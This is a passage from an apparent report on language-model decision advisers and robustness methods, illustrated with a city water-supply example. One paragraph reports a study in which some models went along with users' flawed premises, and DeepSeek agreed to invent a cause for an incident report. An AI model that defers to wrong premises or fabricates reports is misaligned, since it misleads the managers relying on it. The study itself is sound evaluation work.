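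An even split, which Romasanta and colleagues treat as the mark of a neutral model, is a poor standard because a good adviser would also favour one side if it suited most companies. The small effect of context is more worrying. Competing on cost made Walmart and Costco successful, and a model that almost never recommends it will be wrong for companies like them. But the experiments had no right answer for each company, so they can't show how often the advice was wrong or whether the 11% shift helped the companies that needed it.

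The lean probably comes from the training text, in which writers praise innovation and collaboration far more often than cheap, efficient supply chains. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) similarly traces the strengths and weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often patterns occur in that text. This explanation is plausible, but the trials compared answers and did not trace them to the training data. The risk for users is that generic advice can sound tailored. A city could receive a fluent case for the most "sustainable" option, full of details about its own river, when the model would have made much the same case to any other city.

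When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended pursuing both strategies at once. They call this the "hybrid trap", because the two strategies may need conflicting skills and a company that tries both can fail at each. A hybrid is easy to mistake for a robust option. Suppose an adviser tells the city to build a half-size intake and a half-size desalination plant, and each earns exactly half its full payoff. The hybrid brings in 60, 55 and 15 million dollars in the wet, middle and dry futures. The reservoir brings in 70, 65 and 20 million, so it beats the hybrid in every future. Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to treat any hybrid as a warning sign. That seems too strict here, because the adviser can score a combination like any other option and drop it if it does badly.

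### Taking the user's premises as given

An ambiguous question from the user can also cause the problem. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 management scenarios, each with three of four types of ambiguity: missing context, vague definitions, conflicting information and unclear phrasing. They explained the types to four models, with examples, and asked the models to name exactly three per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because any three of the four types include at least two correct ones, and random guessing would score 75%. DeepSeek named a wrong type in half of the scenarios. The models had also been told that each scenario was ambiguous, and an ordinary user's question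 doesn't include that warning.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues then had Gemini make the decisions. In one scenario, a company's AI companion makes some users emotionally dependent. The company's constitution forbids this, an investor wants people to use the product every day, and a coming safety summit may bring new rules. Asked for a definite choice, Gemini recommended launching with ethical guardrails and guessed that the summit would favour them. Management experts then specified that users' health came before the investor's demand and that the summit would restrict addictive designs, and Gemini again recommended guardrails.

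Advice that stays the same when the assumptions change might be robust, or it might be a fashionable default. The experiment couldn't distinguish the two because it resolved each scenario in only one direction. A further test could settle the open points the other way, with the investor's demand first and a lenient summit, and check whether Gemini still recommended guardrails. Ozturk Birim and colleagues report that clearer scenarios led to better decisions overall, with the largest gain in how well the advice followed the stated constraints.

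They also tested for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user who is wrong. In one scenario, management defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini and DeepSeek planned around that figure, and only Claude objected. In another, management wanted half of the customers who bought bottles to switch to tubes without reducing bottle sales. Claude and Gemini challenged this openly, GPT-5.1 identified the contradiction but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek complied. When management demanded an invented cause for an incident report, every model except DeepSeek refused.

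With one scenario for each kind of flaw, there are only twelve responses, too few to rank the models. Still, three of the four models missed the least dramatic flaw, an unreasonable number from the person in charge. A wrong probability looks much like that kind of number. If the council tells its adviser that a dry future has a 5% chance, the adviser may simply calculate with 5%.

Stronger models than any of these are now available. The studies of framing, strategy and management advice used models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The evidence on gambling tasks and ambiguity is a weaker guide to current systems, because it comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025 and open models small enough to run on one computer. A designer can check whichever model the adviser runs on for the faults found in these studies.

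### DeLLMa, an adviser that maximises expected utility

One way to replace these defaults is to make the model work through the decision in stages. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built an adviser that does this according to classical decision theory. The user supplies a goal, a list of options and some background documents, and the system goes through four steps:

1. **List the uncertain factors.** The model names the factors that will affect the goal and a few possible values for each. A state, which is the same thing as a future in the water example, combines one value of every factor. Five factors with three values each make 3⁵ = 243 states.
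2. **Attach probabilities.** The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed table turns the ratings into numbers, and the program rescales them so that they add up to 1 for each factor. It then draws a sample of states, treating the factors as independent.
3. **Elicit utilities.** The program pairs every sampled state with every option, and the model ranks these pairs in batches by how well they serve the user's goal. A Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns head-to-head results into scores, converts the rankings into a utility for each pair.
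4. **Maximise.** Ordinary code averages each option's utility over the sampled states and returns the option with the highest average.

A wrong probability can enter in several places, including the table that converts the model's verbal ratings into points. Suppose the model rates the wet future "likely", the middle one "somewhat likely" and the dry one "somewhat unlikely", and the table gives these phrases 5, 3 and 2 points. The probabilities are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the intake has the highest expected payoff in the water example. If the programmer had given "somewhat unlikely" 2.5 points, the reservoir would have the highest expected payoff, at 56.7 million dollars against 55.2 million, even though the model's ratings were the same.

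Assuming independence can cause larger errors. Suppose a dry climate has a probability of 0.2 and heavy water use by the farmers upstream has a probability of 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.06. But if farmers always pump heavily in a dry climate, it is 0.2, and the adviser has understated the probability of the city's worst case by more than a factor of three. A factor that the model never lists has no effect on the estimate, like the low-cost airlines in the Channel Tunnel forecasts.

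Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on which fruit a California farmer should plant, given a government market report, and which stock to buy for one month, given two years of prices. With GPT-4, DeLLMa chose the fruit that turned out best in 73.3% of cases and the best stock in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that was asked the question directly, scored 33.3% and 35.0%. When the list of fruits was long, models that answered directly often did worse than random guessing, because they tended to choose whichever crop the report described favorably.

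These percentages rest on less evidence than they appear to. The 120 fruit problems are all the possible lists of two or more from the same seven fruits, and the right answer to each depends on a single year's prices and yields. The fruit that did best that year is the right answer in 63 of the 120. The stock problems likewise use seven stocks in one month. Helzner's objection to grading decisions by their results also applies, since a good outcome depends partly on luck and we can't tell luck from judgment using one harvest.

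When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's probabilities with equal ones, its accuracy on the fruit problems fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems out of 120. Both figures come from a version with fewer samples. Claude 3's accuracy fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%. The small drop for GPT-4 suggests that much of its benefit came from comparing the options state by state, and little from knowing which states were likelier. It doesn't show that an adviser can do without probabilities, because equal weights are still probabilities.

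Zhang and colleagues cite IDEA, a 2026 framework by He and co-authors that calibrates the conversion of verbal ratings into probabilities.

DeLLMa also comes close to producing what a robust adviser needs. It scores every option in the same sampled states, which gives it a table like the one in the water example, and only in the last step does it average the scores to pick one answer. A designer could keep the table and look for states in which the winning option does badly, but would first have to replace the scores. Bradley-Terry scores reflect how consistently the model ranks one outcome above another, so they don't show whether the gap between two outcomes is 1 million dollars or 100 million. To calculate regret in dollars, the adviser needs actual payoffs for each option in each future.

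## Setting out the decision: goals, options and futures

Before filling in a table of payoffs, an adviser must decide which options to list as rows, which futures to list as columns and what formula to use for the cells. Applying a scoring rule to the table cannot identify an option or reveal a risk from a future that was left out. Robust Decision Making (RDM), the RAND method for testing and improving a strategy, starts with these choices and revisits them whenever the results show that something is missing.

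### The RDM loop

RDM has five steps:

1. The people who share the decision agree on what to include: their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties, and a model that connects the three.
2. Analysts run each proposed strategy through the model in many futures and store the results.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a strategy misses its goals, which is called scenario discovery.
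4. They compare the strategies under those conditions, so that everyone can see what each choice gives up.
5. They design better strategies or add harsher futures and run the model again. If the results show that they framed the problem badly, they go back to the first step.

Because the testing comes before the argument about probabilities, the farmers and the climate scientists can agree to test the reservoir in a very dry future without agreeing on how likely that future is. People propose strategies and draw conclusions, and the computer searches for futures that prove them wrong. An AI adviser can start the loop with the option it would have recommended anyway, which in the water example is the river intake.

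For the first step, RAND's analysts sort everything into a table with four parts, known as XLRM after the letters they use for them. Here it is for the water example:

| Part | What it holds | Water example |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertain factors | Things that affect the result but that the city does not control | River flow, growth in demand, pumping by farmers upstream, the price of electricity |
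| L: levers | Actions the city can take | Intake, reservoir, leak repair, desalination, their sizes and dates, and doing nothing |
| R: relationships | How factors and levers produce results | Water stored next year = water stored now + inflow + new supply − demand − losses; what each shortage costs |
| M: measures of success | How the city will judge the results | Net benefit in dollars, days of water restrictions, summer flow left in the river |

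Filling in the table shows people what kind of disagreement they have. The council's dispute about the river, for example, is over the measures. Some items can move from one part of the table to another. Pumping by the farmers is an uncertain factor if the city can't influence it, but it becomes a lever if the city can pay them to pump less. The original table for the water decision, with three climates and one payoff, covers only a small part of what this one does.

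### Listing the goals

Language models list goals quickly but are less good at choosing among them. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, had GPT-4o Mini write goals for six decisions, such as how to evacuate large buildings and which early-stage drugs to develop. Experienced analysts had already published careful lists for all six. Simon and Siebert scored the AI's lists from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, and at least one author of each original list reviewed the scores. The median scores were 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but only 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Both of the AI's evacuation lists had 20 goals but left out the risk to rescuers. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original evacuation list, thought the AI's lists were better than most people could produce but not good enough for a careful analysis.

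Many of the 20 goals were means to other goals on the same list. In the water example, "maximise storage" matters mainly because storage prevents shortages. If the city scores both storage and shortages, it credits the reservoir twice for the same benefit. Detailed instructions to avoid such goals barely helped, raising 15 of 54 scores and lowering 6. Current models may well do better, but they can't look up what a particular council cares about if nobody has written it down.

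People who first see an AI's fluent list of 20 goals may not notice that their own main concern is missing. Writing their own list first can reduce this risk. In the method that Simon and Siebert recommend, as summarised in MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, the people deciding write their list, the AI then writes another, and the people merge the two.

### Choosing the futures

Each uncertain factor needs a range wide enough to include every informed party's view. The historical record is useful for checking the range but should not limit it, because the city's plant may operate in a climate outside that record. If nobody can defend an endpoint, analysts can worsen the factor's value until the favoured option fails, then ask whether anyone can rule that value out.

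Three futures are enough to explain a decision rule but too few to test a plan, partly because they leave large gaps. The three columns in the water example don't show where one option overtakes another or starts to lose money between futures. If payoffs change linearly from the middle future to the dry one, desalination overtakes the reservoir less than a quarter of the way along, and the intake starts to lose money 60% of the way along.

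Storylines also miss combinations of uncertain factors. Suppose the price of electricity doubles, which adds 60 million dollars to the cost of running the desalination plant and hardly affects the other options. In a dry future, the plant's payoff falls from 70 million to 10 million, and leak repair, at 40 million, becomes the best option, which it isn't in any of the original three futures. The four uncertain factors in the framing table, with three possible values each, give 81 combinations, and three storylines cover three of them.

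Running every combination soon becomes impossible. Thirty factors with three values each give about 206 trillion. Analysts therefore often use Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of futures evenly over the range of every factor. To draw five futures, they divide each range into five equal strips, take one value at random from each strip, and then combine the values of the different factors at random. With three factors, the result might look like this:

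| Future | Change in river flow (−40% to +10%) | Growth in demand (0 to 50%) | Electricity price (1 to 2 times today's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −36% | 24% | 1.7 |
| 2 | −22% | 3% | 1.1 |
| 3 | −15% | 47% | 1.5 |
| 4 | −4% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 5 | +7% | 38% | 1.3 |

Every strip of every factor appears exactly once. Five purely random draws could easily have put four of the five river flows in the wetter half.

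A real study would use hundreds or thousands of futures, but even that many, spread evenly, can miss combinations of extreme values. All four factors in the framing table fall in their worst fifth in only about one future in 625, so a sample of 500 has a 45% chance of missing that combination. Pairing values at random also ignores connections between factors, such as farmers pumping more when the climate is dry, unless the analysts build them into the model. Spreading futures evenly is a way to search the possibilities and does not assign them probabilities.

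### 1,611 futures for a carbon tax

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) show how much work can go into constructing the futures. They asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gases with a carbon tax alone or add a subsidy for low-emission energy. Their model simulates many energy users who choose among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies and learn from one another's experience. A technology may get cheaper as more users adopt it.

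The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert searched for plausible combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising candidates, instead of sampling evenly. The algorithm looked for combinations that fitted the emissions and market shares of 1995. It rejected any in which a technology grew from 1% to 50% of the market in under 20 years, much faster than energy technologies had historically spread. It found 1,611 combinations that passed these tests. Their projections of emissions in the 21st century differed more than tenfold, so a model that fits the record may still predict the future poorly.

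Each lever was a rule that responded to events. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but it dropped back to $100 if the economy shrank. The subsidy covered 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended once that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if the technology had not reached a fifth of the market.

Robalino and Lempert then used the 1,611 combinations to find out which parameters mattered most. A statistical analysis pointed to four that strongly affected whether low-emission technology would have more than 20% of the market in 2045:

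- how far its cost falls as more people use it
- how quickly users learn from one another
- how much users dislike risk
- how much their preferences differ

They added climate change damage as a fifth parameter, then compared the policies on a grid of values for these five, holding the other parameters at their averages.

The tax alone did best when the four market effects were all small. In other cases, the tax and subsidy together usually had less regret. The subsidy alone was never the best option. A government would prefer the combination even if it put the odds that the market effects were important at only about one to two. Stating this threshold is more useful than just recommending a policy, because a government that disagrees can see which belief it would have to defend.

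Holding more than 35 parameters at their averages could easily have hidden exceptions, so Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across the full ranges for cases in which the tax alone did better. They found some, for example where users did not learn from one another at all, or where higher energy costs did not slow the economy. Such a search can't prove that there are no other exceptions, but computing is now so cheap that an AI adviser could run one for almost any recommendation it can simulate.

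Sampling within one formula would not reveal errors in the model's structure. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert had tied climate damage to each year's emissions instead of to the gas accumulated in the air, and the results were less favourable to the combined policy. When experts disagree about the relationships in a model, the adviser needs to run more than one model.

### Finding options worth comparing

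The list of options should start with doing nothing. The payoffs in the water example are net benefits, so doing nothing scores zero in every future. Adding this option makes the intake look worse, because in a dry future the city would have been 40 million dollars better off doing nothing. Leak repair beats doing nothing in all three futures.

When the city has several goals, a computer can search for good compromises. It drops any plan if another plan does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Economists call the remaining plans the Pareto set. Within this set, the city can do better on one goal only by doing worse on another. For large problems, analysts use evolutionary algorithms, which work like the search for Robalino and Lempert's futures but breed plans instead of futures. Four neighbouring cities in North Carolina, including Raleigh and Durham, used such a search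 to help coordinate their water plans.

These searches often use a single best-estimate future and test for robustness only afterwards, which can remove good options too early. Suppose the intake leaves 50% of the river's summer flow, the reservoir 60%, and leak repair and desalination 90% each. In the middle future, the reservoir beats the intake on both payoff and river flow, and desalination beats leak repair on payoff and matches it on flow. The search would therefore drop the intake and leak repair, even though the intake is the best option in a wet future and leak repair has the highest worst-case payoff of the four. Repeating the search in several futures and keeping any plan that survives in at least one is safer. Analysts working on the Colorado River basin similarly found the best portfolio of projects separately in many futures and noted which projects kept appearing.

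Brill and colleagues proposed another approach in 1982, called modelling to generate alternatives. They reasoned that a planning model always leaves out some goals, so a plan that costs slightly more than the cheapest may be better overall. The computer therefore looks for plans that are nearly as cheap as the best but as different from it as possible:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Set a limit, such as 5% above its cost.
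3. Within that limit, find the plan that makes the least use of whatever the earlier plans relied on.
4. Repeat until the search stops producing new plans.

The city needs 100 million litres a day. In this example, which uses made-up costs, each million litres of daily supply costs $2.0 million from the intake, $2.1 million from the reservoir and $2.2 million from desalination. The cheapest plan uses only the intake and costs $200 million, so the limit is $210 million. Within that limit, the plan that uses the intake least gets all its water from the reservoir and costs $210 million. The plan that draws least on the intake and reservoir combined gets half its water from desalination and half from the intake, also for $210 million. The council can then choose among three very different plans with nearly the same cost, based on considerations the model left out, such as the river.

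All three plans are close to the best under one set of costs, but that does not make them robust. Plans that depend on different things are less likely to fail together, so they are good candidates for testing. The method also suits language models, which often give much the same advice whatever the case. A designer can show the model the options it has already listed, ask for one that relies on a different main source, and use ordinary code to check the cost.

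### From a description to a working model

An adviser also has to build the model itself. Pei and colleagues, whose experiment with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant came up earlier, divided this job into four steps, with a person checking the result of each. ChatGPT listed the parts of the model, added the viewpoints of other people involved, merged the viewpoints into one model, and wrote the code. Pei and colleagues went through each case four times and counted the corrections they had to make. On average, these were:

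| Step | Lake pollution | Electricity market, full description | Electricity market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Add viewpoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Merge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the code | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The errors in the code were serious. In one run on the lake problem, ChatGPT used the wrong random distribution for natural pollution and a crude search that missed the level at which the lake is ruined. A program with errors like these can still run, producing wrong numbers until someone tests it against a known answer. After the corrections, the lake programs matched the standard published version except for random variation. *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which gave similar results with ChatGPT-5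 and slightly worse ones with other common models.

The researchers judged a model correct if it matched a description they already had in mind. That is a reasonable test of translation, but it sometimes counted thoughtful suggestions against ChatGPT. In the brief electricity case, ChatGPT suggested that some quantities might change over the long term, and the researchers had it remove this because they meant those quantities to be constant. They also chose the Instant version over the slower Thinking version partly because Thinking kept adding parts that nobody had mentioned. A real client, like the planners of the Channel Tunnel, might need such additions.

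*LAMDA* (short for "large LAnguage Model as Decision Analyst") produces an influence diagram instead of a simulation. The diagram shows decisions, uncertain events and goals as shapes, with arrows wherever one affects another. In the water example, an arrow from climate to the farmers' pumping would prevent the mistake of treating the two as independent. LAMDA has a language model write out the parts of the diagram, check them, and regenerate any that have problems. On a new collection of typical decision problems, this led to better decisions than asking the model directly or telling it to reason step by step. LAMDA's developers also applied it to discussions among disease-control experts about an imaginary pandemic. The test problems involve risk, so the results provide little evidence about cases where people dispute the probabilities. A person still has to review the diagram, but a council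 can inspect a page of arrows much more easily than a thousand lines of code.

### Letting agents write the futures

*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of AI agents to develop possible futures. The user supplies a title, a short description and a period of years. One agent then gathers background from papers and news. Others play the interested parties, who state their positions in turn until one of them makes a decision. Expert agents then work out the decision's effects over the next few years, and another agent writes alternative scenarios that differ in how one major uncertainty turns out. The user or the program picks one scenario, and the next round starts from there.

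Zeng and colleagues tried this on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, in which farm emissions exceed EU limits, using three rounds that covered 2026 to 2041. In the scenario the program selected in the first round, farmers reject the new policies, falsify their reports and sabotage the monitoring equipment. Someone building a numerical model of nitrogen would probably have assumed the measurements were accurate. The city's model could have the same weakness if it relies on farmers to report how much they pump, so agents like these may be most useful for adding to the list of uncertain factors.

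The checking was fairly weak. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the results "strong" on four dimensions and "adequate" on three. It made some good criticisms, for instance that the agriculture minister kept enacting policies alone during a supposed legislative deadlock, and that each round offered only two branches although the agents had found more uncertainties. Such a rating can show whether a story is coherent and cites its evidence, but not whether the set of stories covers what could happen. Zeng and colleagues report no audit by human experts, though they include one in the workflow they propose for real use.

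Coverage was the main limitation. Three rounds with two branches each give eight possible paths, and Zeng and colleagues followed two to keep the demonstration simple. Both end in a stable situation by 2041, but the branches left out include a collapse of governance and an irreversible loss of biodiversity. Claude's evaluation warns against concluding from the two paths that the crisis will settle down. The output is also mostly narrative, so an adviser would still need a model to turn it into payoffs.

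### Ten plans in eight seconds

In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has tested how fast software can produce options. The task in DASH-2 was to plan strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Major General Robert Claude attributed the errors partly to developers having only two weeks to build their tools.

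When drafting takes seconds, most of the time goes to checking. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff needed to write three. Subtle errors make this worse because only an expert will notice them.

The software improved quickly. The Air Force reported that in DASH-3, 97% of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. This largely removes the objection that fast plans are bad, although if errors were independent, a list of ten plans would still include at least one unworkable plan about a quarter of the time. The Air Force was reporting on its own programme, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

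A plan is viable if it would work with the aircraft, weapons, targets and weather in the exercise. To find out whether it is robust, the Air Force would have to test whether it still worked when those facts changed, for example if clouds moved in or a tanker aircraft failed to arrive. A system that writes a plan in under a second could run thousands of such tests in the time staff take to write three plans, which may be a better use of its speed than writing more plans.

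### Signs of a badly framed decision

Most failures at this stage leave signs that a user can look for before anyone scores the options:

| Failure | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The futures all resemble the recent past | Every range stays within the historical record, and the favoured option passes everywhere | Make each factor worse until the option fails, then ask who can rule that value out |
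| The options are rewordings of one another | Their payoffs are nearly the same in every future | Keep one, and search for a plan that relies on something else |
| "Do nothing" is missing | Every option involves building or buying something | Add the current course as a row and score it in the same futures |
| Nobody can check the model | Nobody can say where a number came from or work out one case by hand | Simplify the model, and test it on a past year and on cases with obvious answers |

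Comparing options' payoffs makes it obvious when one is just a rewording of another, which is easy to miss in prose. An adviser might propose a "phased, community-led storage programme" that sounds quite different from the reservoir, but if it pays 68, 64 and 21 million dollars and the reservoir pays 70, 65 and 20, the city gains almost nothing by adding it to the list.

Obvious cases are a good test of a model because the council can judge the answers without reading the code. With no rain and no other supply, the reservoir should run dry. More rain should never leave the reservoir with less water, and running the model on a past year from the city's records should produce roughly the shortages people remember. If the model fails any of these tests, the city should fix it before relying on the payoffs.

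## Scoring options across futures

When the council trusts its table, the adviser still has to turn each row into a single score before it can rank the options. A robustness measure is a formula for doing this without stated probabilities. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, break the common measures down into three steps:

1. Convert the payoffs. The analyst can leave them as they are, turn them into regrets, or mark each one as a pass or a fail.
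2. Select the futures that count, which may be all of them or only the worst.
3. Combine what is left into one number, for example by averaging.

Before scoring, the adviser can drop dominated options, using the Pareto test described earlier with futures in place of goals. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, says this step is close to universally accepted, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining options. In the water example, all four options remain because each beats every other in at least one future.

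### The worst case, the best case and a mix

The statistician Abraham Wald's rule, called maximin, looks only at the worst payoff:

score = lowest payoff of the option over all futures

The lowest payoffs are -40 million dollars for the intake, 20 million for the reservoir, 40 million for leak repair and 20 million for desalination, so the rule picks leak repair. If the three futures cover what can happen, leak repair pays the city at least 40 million dollars. However, it isn't the best option in any of the three. Doss-Gollin repeats a warning from a 1977 paper by Matalas and Fiering that a design with the same modest payoff in every future scores well on worst-case measures but is never the best choice.

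An optimist could use the highest payoff instead and build the intake for its 100 million. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, with a weight w between 0 and 1 that expresses how optimistic the person is:

score = w × highest payoff + (1 − w) × lowest payoff

At w = 0.5 the intake scores 30, the reservoir 45, leak repair 40 and desalination 45. Leak repair scores highest when w is below 0.4, the intake scores highest when w is above two thirds, and the reservoir and desalination tie for first place in between. They tie because both range from 20 to 70 million and the formula ignores the middle future, in which the reservoir earns 15 million more than desalination. Mogensen and Thorstad object to a closely related rule on the same grounds, that it gives the extremes too much influence.

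The weight is a matter of temperament, and software can easily set it without anyone noticing. *rapid.robustness.metrics package*, the documentation for one program that computes these measures, lists a default weight of 0.5 for the Hurwicz function. An AI adviser that keeps that default decides for the city how optimistic to be.

### Minimax regret

Savage's rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

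score = largest regret of the option over all futures

| Option | Regret in wet future | Regret in middle future | Regret in dry future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: river intake | 0 | 5 | 110 | 110 |
| B: reservoir | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| C: leak repair | 60 | 25 | 30 | 60 |
| D: desalination | 80 | 15 | 0 | 80 |

The reservoir scores best. If the city builds it, the city will be at most 50 million dollars worse off than if it had chosen whichever option on the list turns out to be best.

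Minimax regret and maximin give the same choice only in special cases, although *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse them. One such case is when the best available payoff is the same in every future, because an option's regret is then that fixed payoff minus the option's own.

Regret can also be measured as a fraction of the best payoff instead of an amount of money. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that planners use both versions. In the water example, the two versions lead to different choices. The reservoir's regret of 50 million in a dry future is 71% of the 70 million the city could have had. Leak repair never falls more than 60% short of the best payoff, so it wins under the fractional version. An adviser that reports only "minimax regret" doesn't say which version it used, though the choice determines which option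 wins.

The main argument for minimax regret over maximin is that some futures are bad whatever anyone does. Suppose a dry climate also obliges the city to pay farmers 60 million dollars in drought relief. Every payoff in the dry column falls by 60 million, the options' lowest payoffs become -100, -40, -20 and 10, and maximin now picks desalination. The regrets don't change, so minimax regret still picks the reservoir. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives a real case. If British homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure, and that cost could sway a worst-case choice of power stations even though it is unrelated to them. The switch to desalination could be reasonable, since a city that is short of money in a dry future would value extra income more then. But the city should be able to give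 that as its reason, and maximin makes the switch whether or not the reason applies.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, with each cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing by expected cost would give 0.325, the lowest average possible without knowing the future. Minimax regret was only 0.004 above that, though real payoffs are not random numbers and real futures are seldom equally likely.

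### How the menu changes the answer

Suppose someone adds a fifth option, E, an oversized desalination complex that pays -50, 0 and 100 million dollars in the wet, middle and dry futures. Nobody in the city's dispute would build it. Even with a 0.5 chance of a dry future and a 0.2 chance of a wet one, its expected value is 40 million, compared with 54 million for the ordinary desalination plant. But adding E raises the best payoff in the dry future from 70 to 100 million, which increases every other option's regret in that future by 30 million.

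| Option | Largest regret without E | With E | With E's dry payoff inflated to 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: river intake | 110 | 140 | 165 |
| B: reservoir | 50 | 80 | 105 |
| C: leak repair | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| D: desalination | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| E: oversized complex | – | 150 | 150 |

Adding the complex changes the recommendation from the reservoir to leak repair, even though the complex has the largest regret on the list. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects can exploit this. As the last column shows, a company that wants to sell the city an ordinary desalination plant could also submit the complex and claim that it would earn 125 million in a dry future, and the rule would then recommend the ordinary plant. An AI adviser that writes the list of options can also change the recommendation, even by accident, since the choice between the reservoir and leak repair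 may depend on whether it includes the complex.

The original recommendation depended just as much on which options were listed. If the intake is removed, perhaps because the river authority refuses a permit, the best payoff in the wet future drops to 70 million. The largest regret is then 30 million for leak repair and 50 million for the reservoir, so leak repair becomes the recommendation.

Comparing options two at a time does not solve the problem. Suppose plan A pays 0, 20 and 10 million in the three futures, plan B pays 10, 0 and 20 million, and plan C pays 20, 10 and 0 million. When only A and B are compared, A's largest regret is 10 million and B's is 20 million, so A wins. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A. An adviser that compared two plans and then compared the winner with the third could make any of the three win by changing the order of the comparisons.

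The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Manski defends the rule by arguing that its results matter more than whether it satisfies an axiom. The rule picks the option that is nearest to the best across all futures, and when there is a single winner, no other option can dominate it. There is also an argument for letting the list of options affect the choice. If the complex is a serious proposal, a city stuck with a reservoir in a dry climate really has missed the chance of 100 million dollars. This defence works only for options that the city could and might build, so the adviser has to check that every option on the list meets that condition.

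*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on a weaker condition that minimax regret does satisfy: a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it is strictly the best in some future. Adding a rewording or a weak hybrid of existing options therefore doesn't change that choice. The adviser can find the option with the best payoff in each future, remove these options one at a time, and check whether the recommendation changes.

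The choice of futures matters in a similar way. Each option's largest regret in the original table comes from the wet or dry future, so deleting the middle future would not change the result. But if the adviser had imagined a slightly harsher dry future in which the reservoir earned 5 million instead of 20 million, with the other payoffs unchanged, the reservoir's largest regret would be 65 million and leak repair would be the minimax choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a plan consists of n adjustable quantities, and the set of possible plans and the costs are suitably well behaved, at most n + 1 futures determine the minimax answer. Under those conditions, a city choosing only the size of its reservoir could simulate a thousand futures, but at most two would determine the answer. They write that planners may replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a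 few scenarios.

One remedy they describe is to use whatever weak judgements about likelihood people do share. Suppose everyone agrees that neither extreme is more likely than the middle future. The adviser then finds each option's largest expected regret over all the probabilities that fit this judgement:

score = largest probability-weighted average regret over all allowed sets of probabilities

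The reservoir has the best score at 26.7, followed by leak repair at 42.5, desalination at 47.5 and the intake at 57.5. The reservoir still ranks first if the complex is added to the list or the intake is removed. The inflated claim of 125 million would put desalination first, with a score of 50 against 52.5, so the remedy reduces the dependence on the list of options but does not remove it.

### The share of futures that meet a threshold

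A satisficing measure counts the futures in which an option is good enough:

score = number of futures in which the payoff is at least the threshold ÷ number of futures

Planners often call this count the domain criterion too, after Starr's rule. Here is the number of futures, out of three, in which each option passes:

| Threshold in millions of dollars | A: river intake | B: reservoir | C: leak repair | D: desalination |
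|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 65 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 30 million, only leak repair passes in every future, but at 50 million it passes in none. The reservoir passes in the most futures at 65 million, and the intake does at 80 million. Adding the oversized complex wouldn't change any of these counts, but whoever sets the threshold can largely determine which option comes out ahead. The threshold should therefore come from something outside the analysis, such as the city's yearly debt payment.

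The count also gives a near miss the same weight as a disaster. In the dry future, the reservoir's gain of 20 million dollars and the intake's loss of 40 million each count as one failure against a threshold of 30 million. The adviser can easily fix this by also reporting each option's largest shortfall, which is 10 million dollars for the reservoir and 70 million for the intake.

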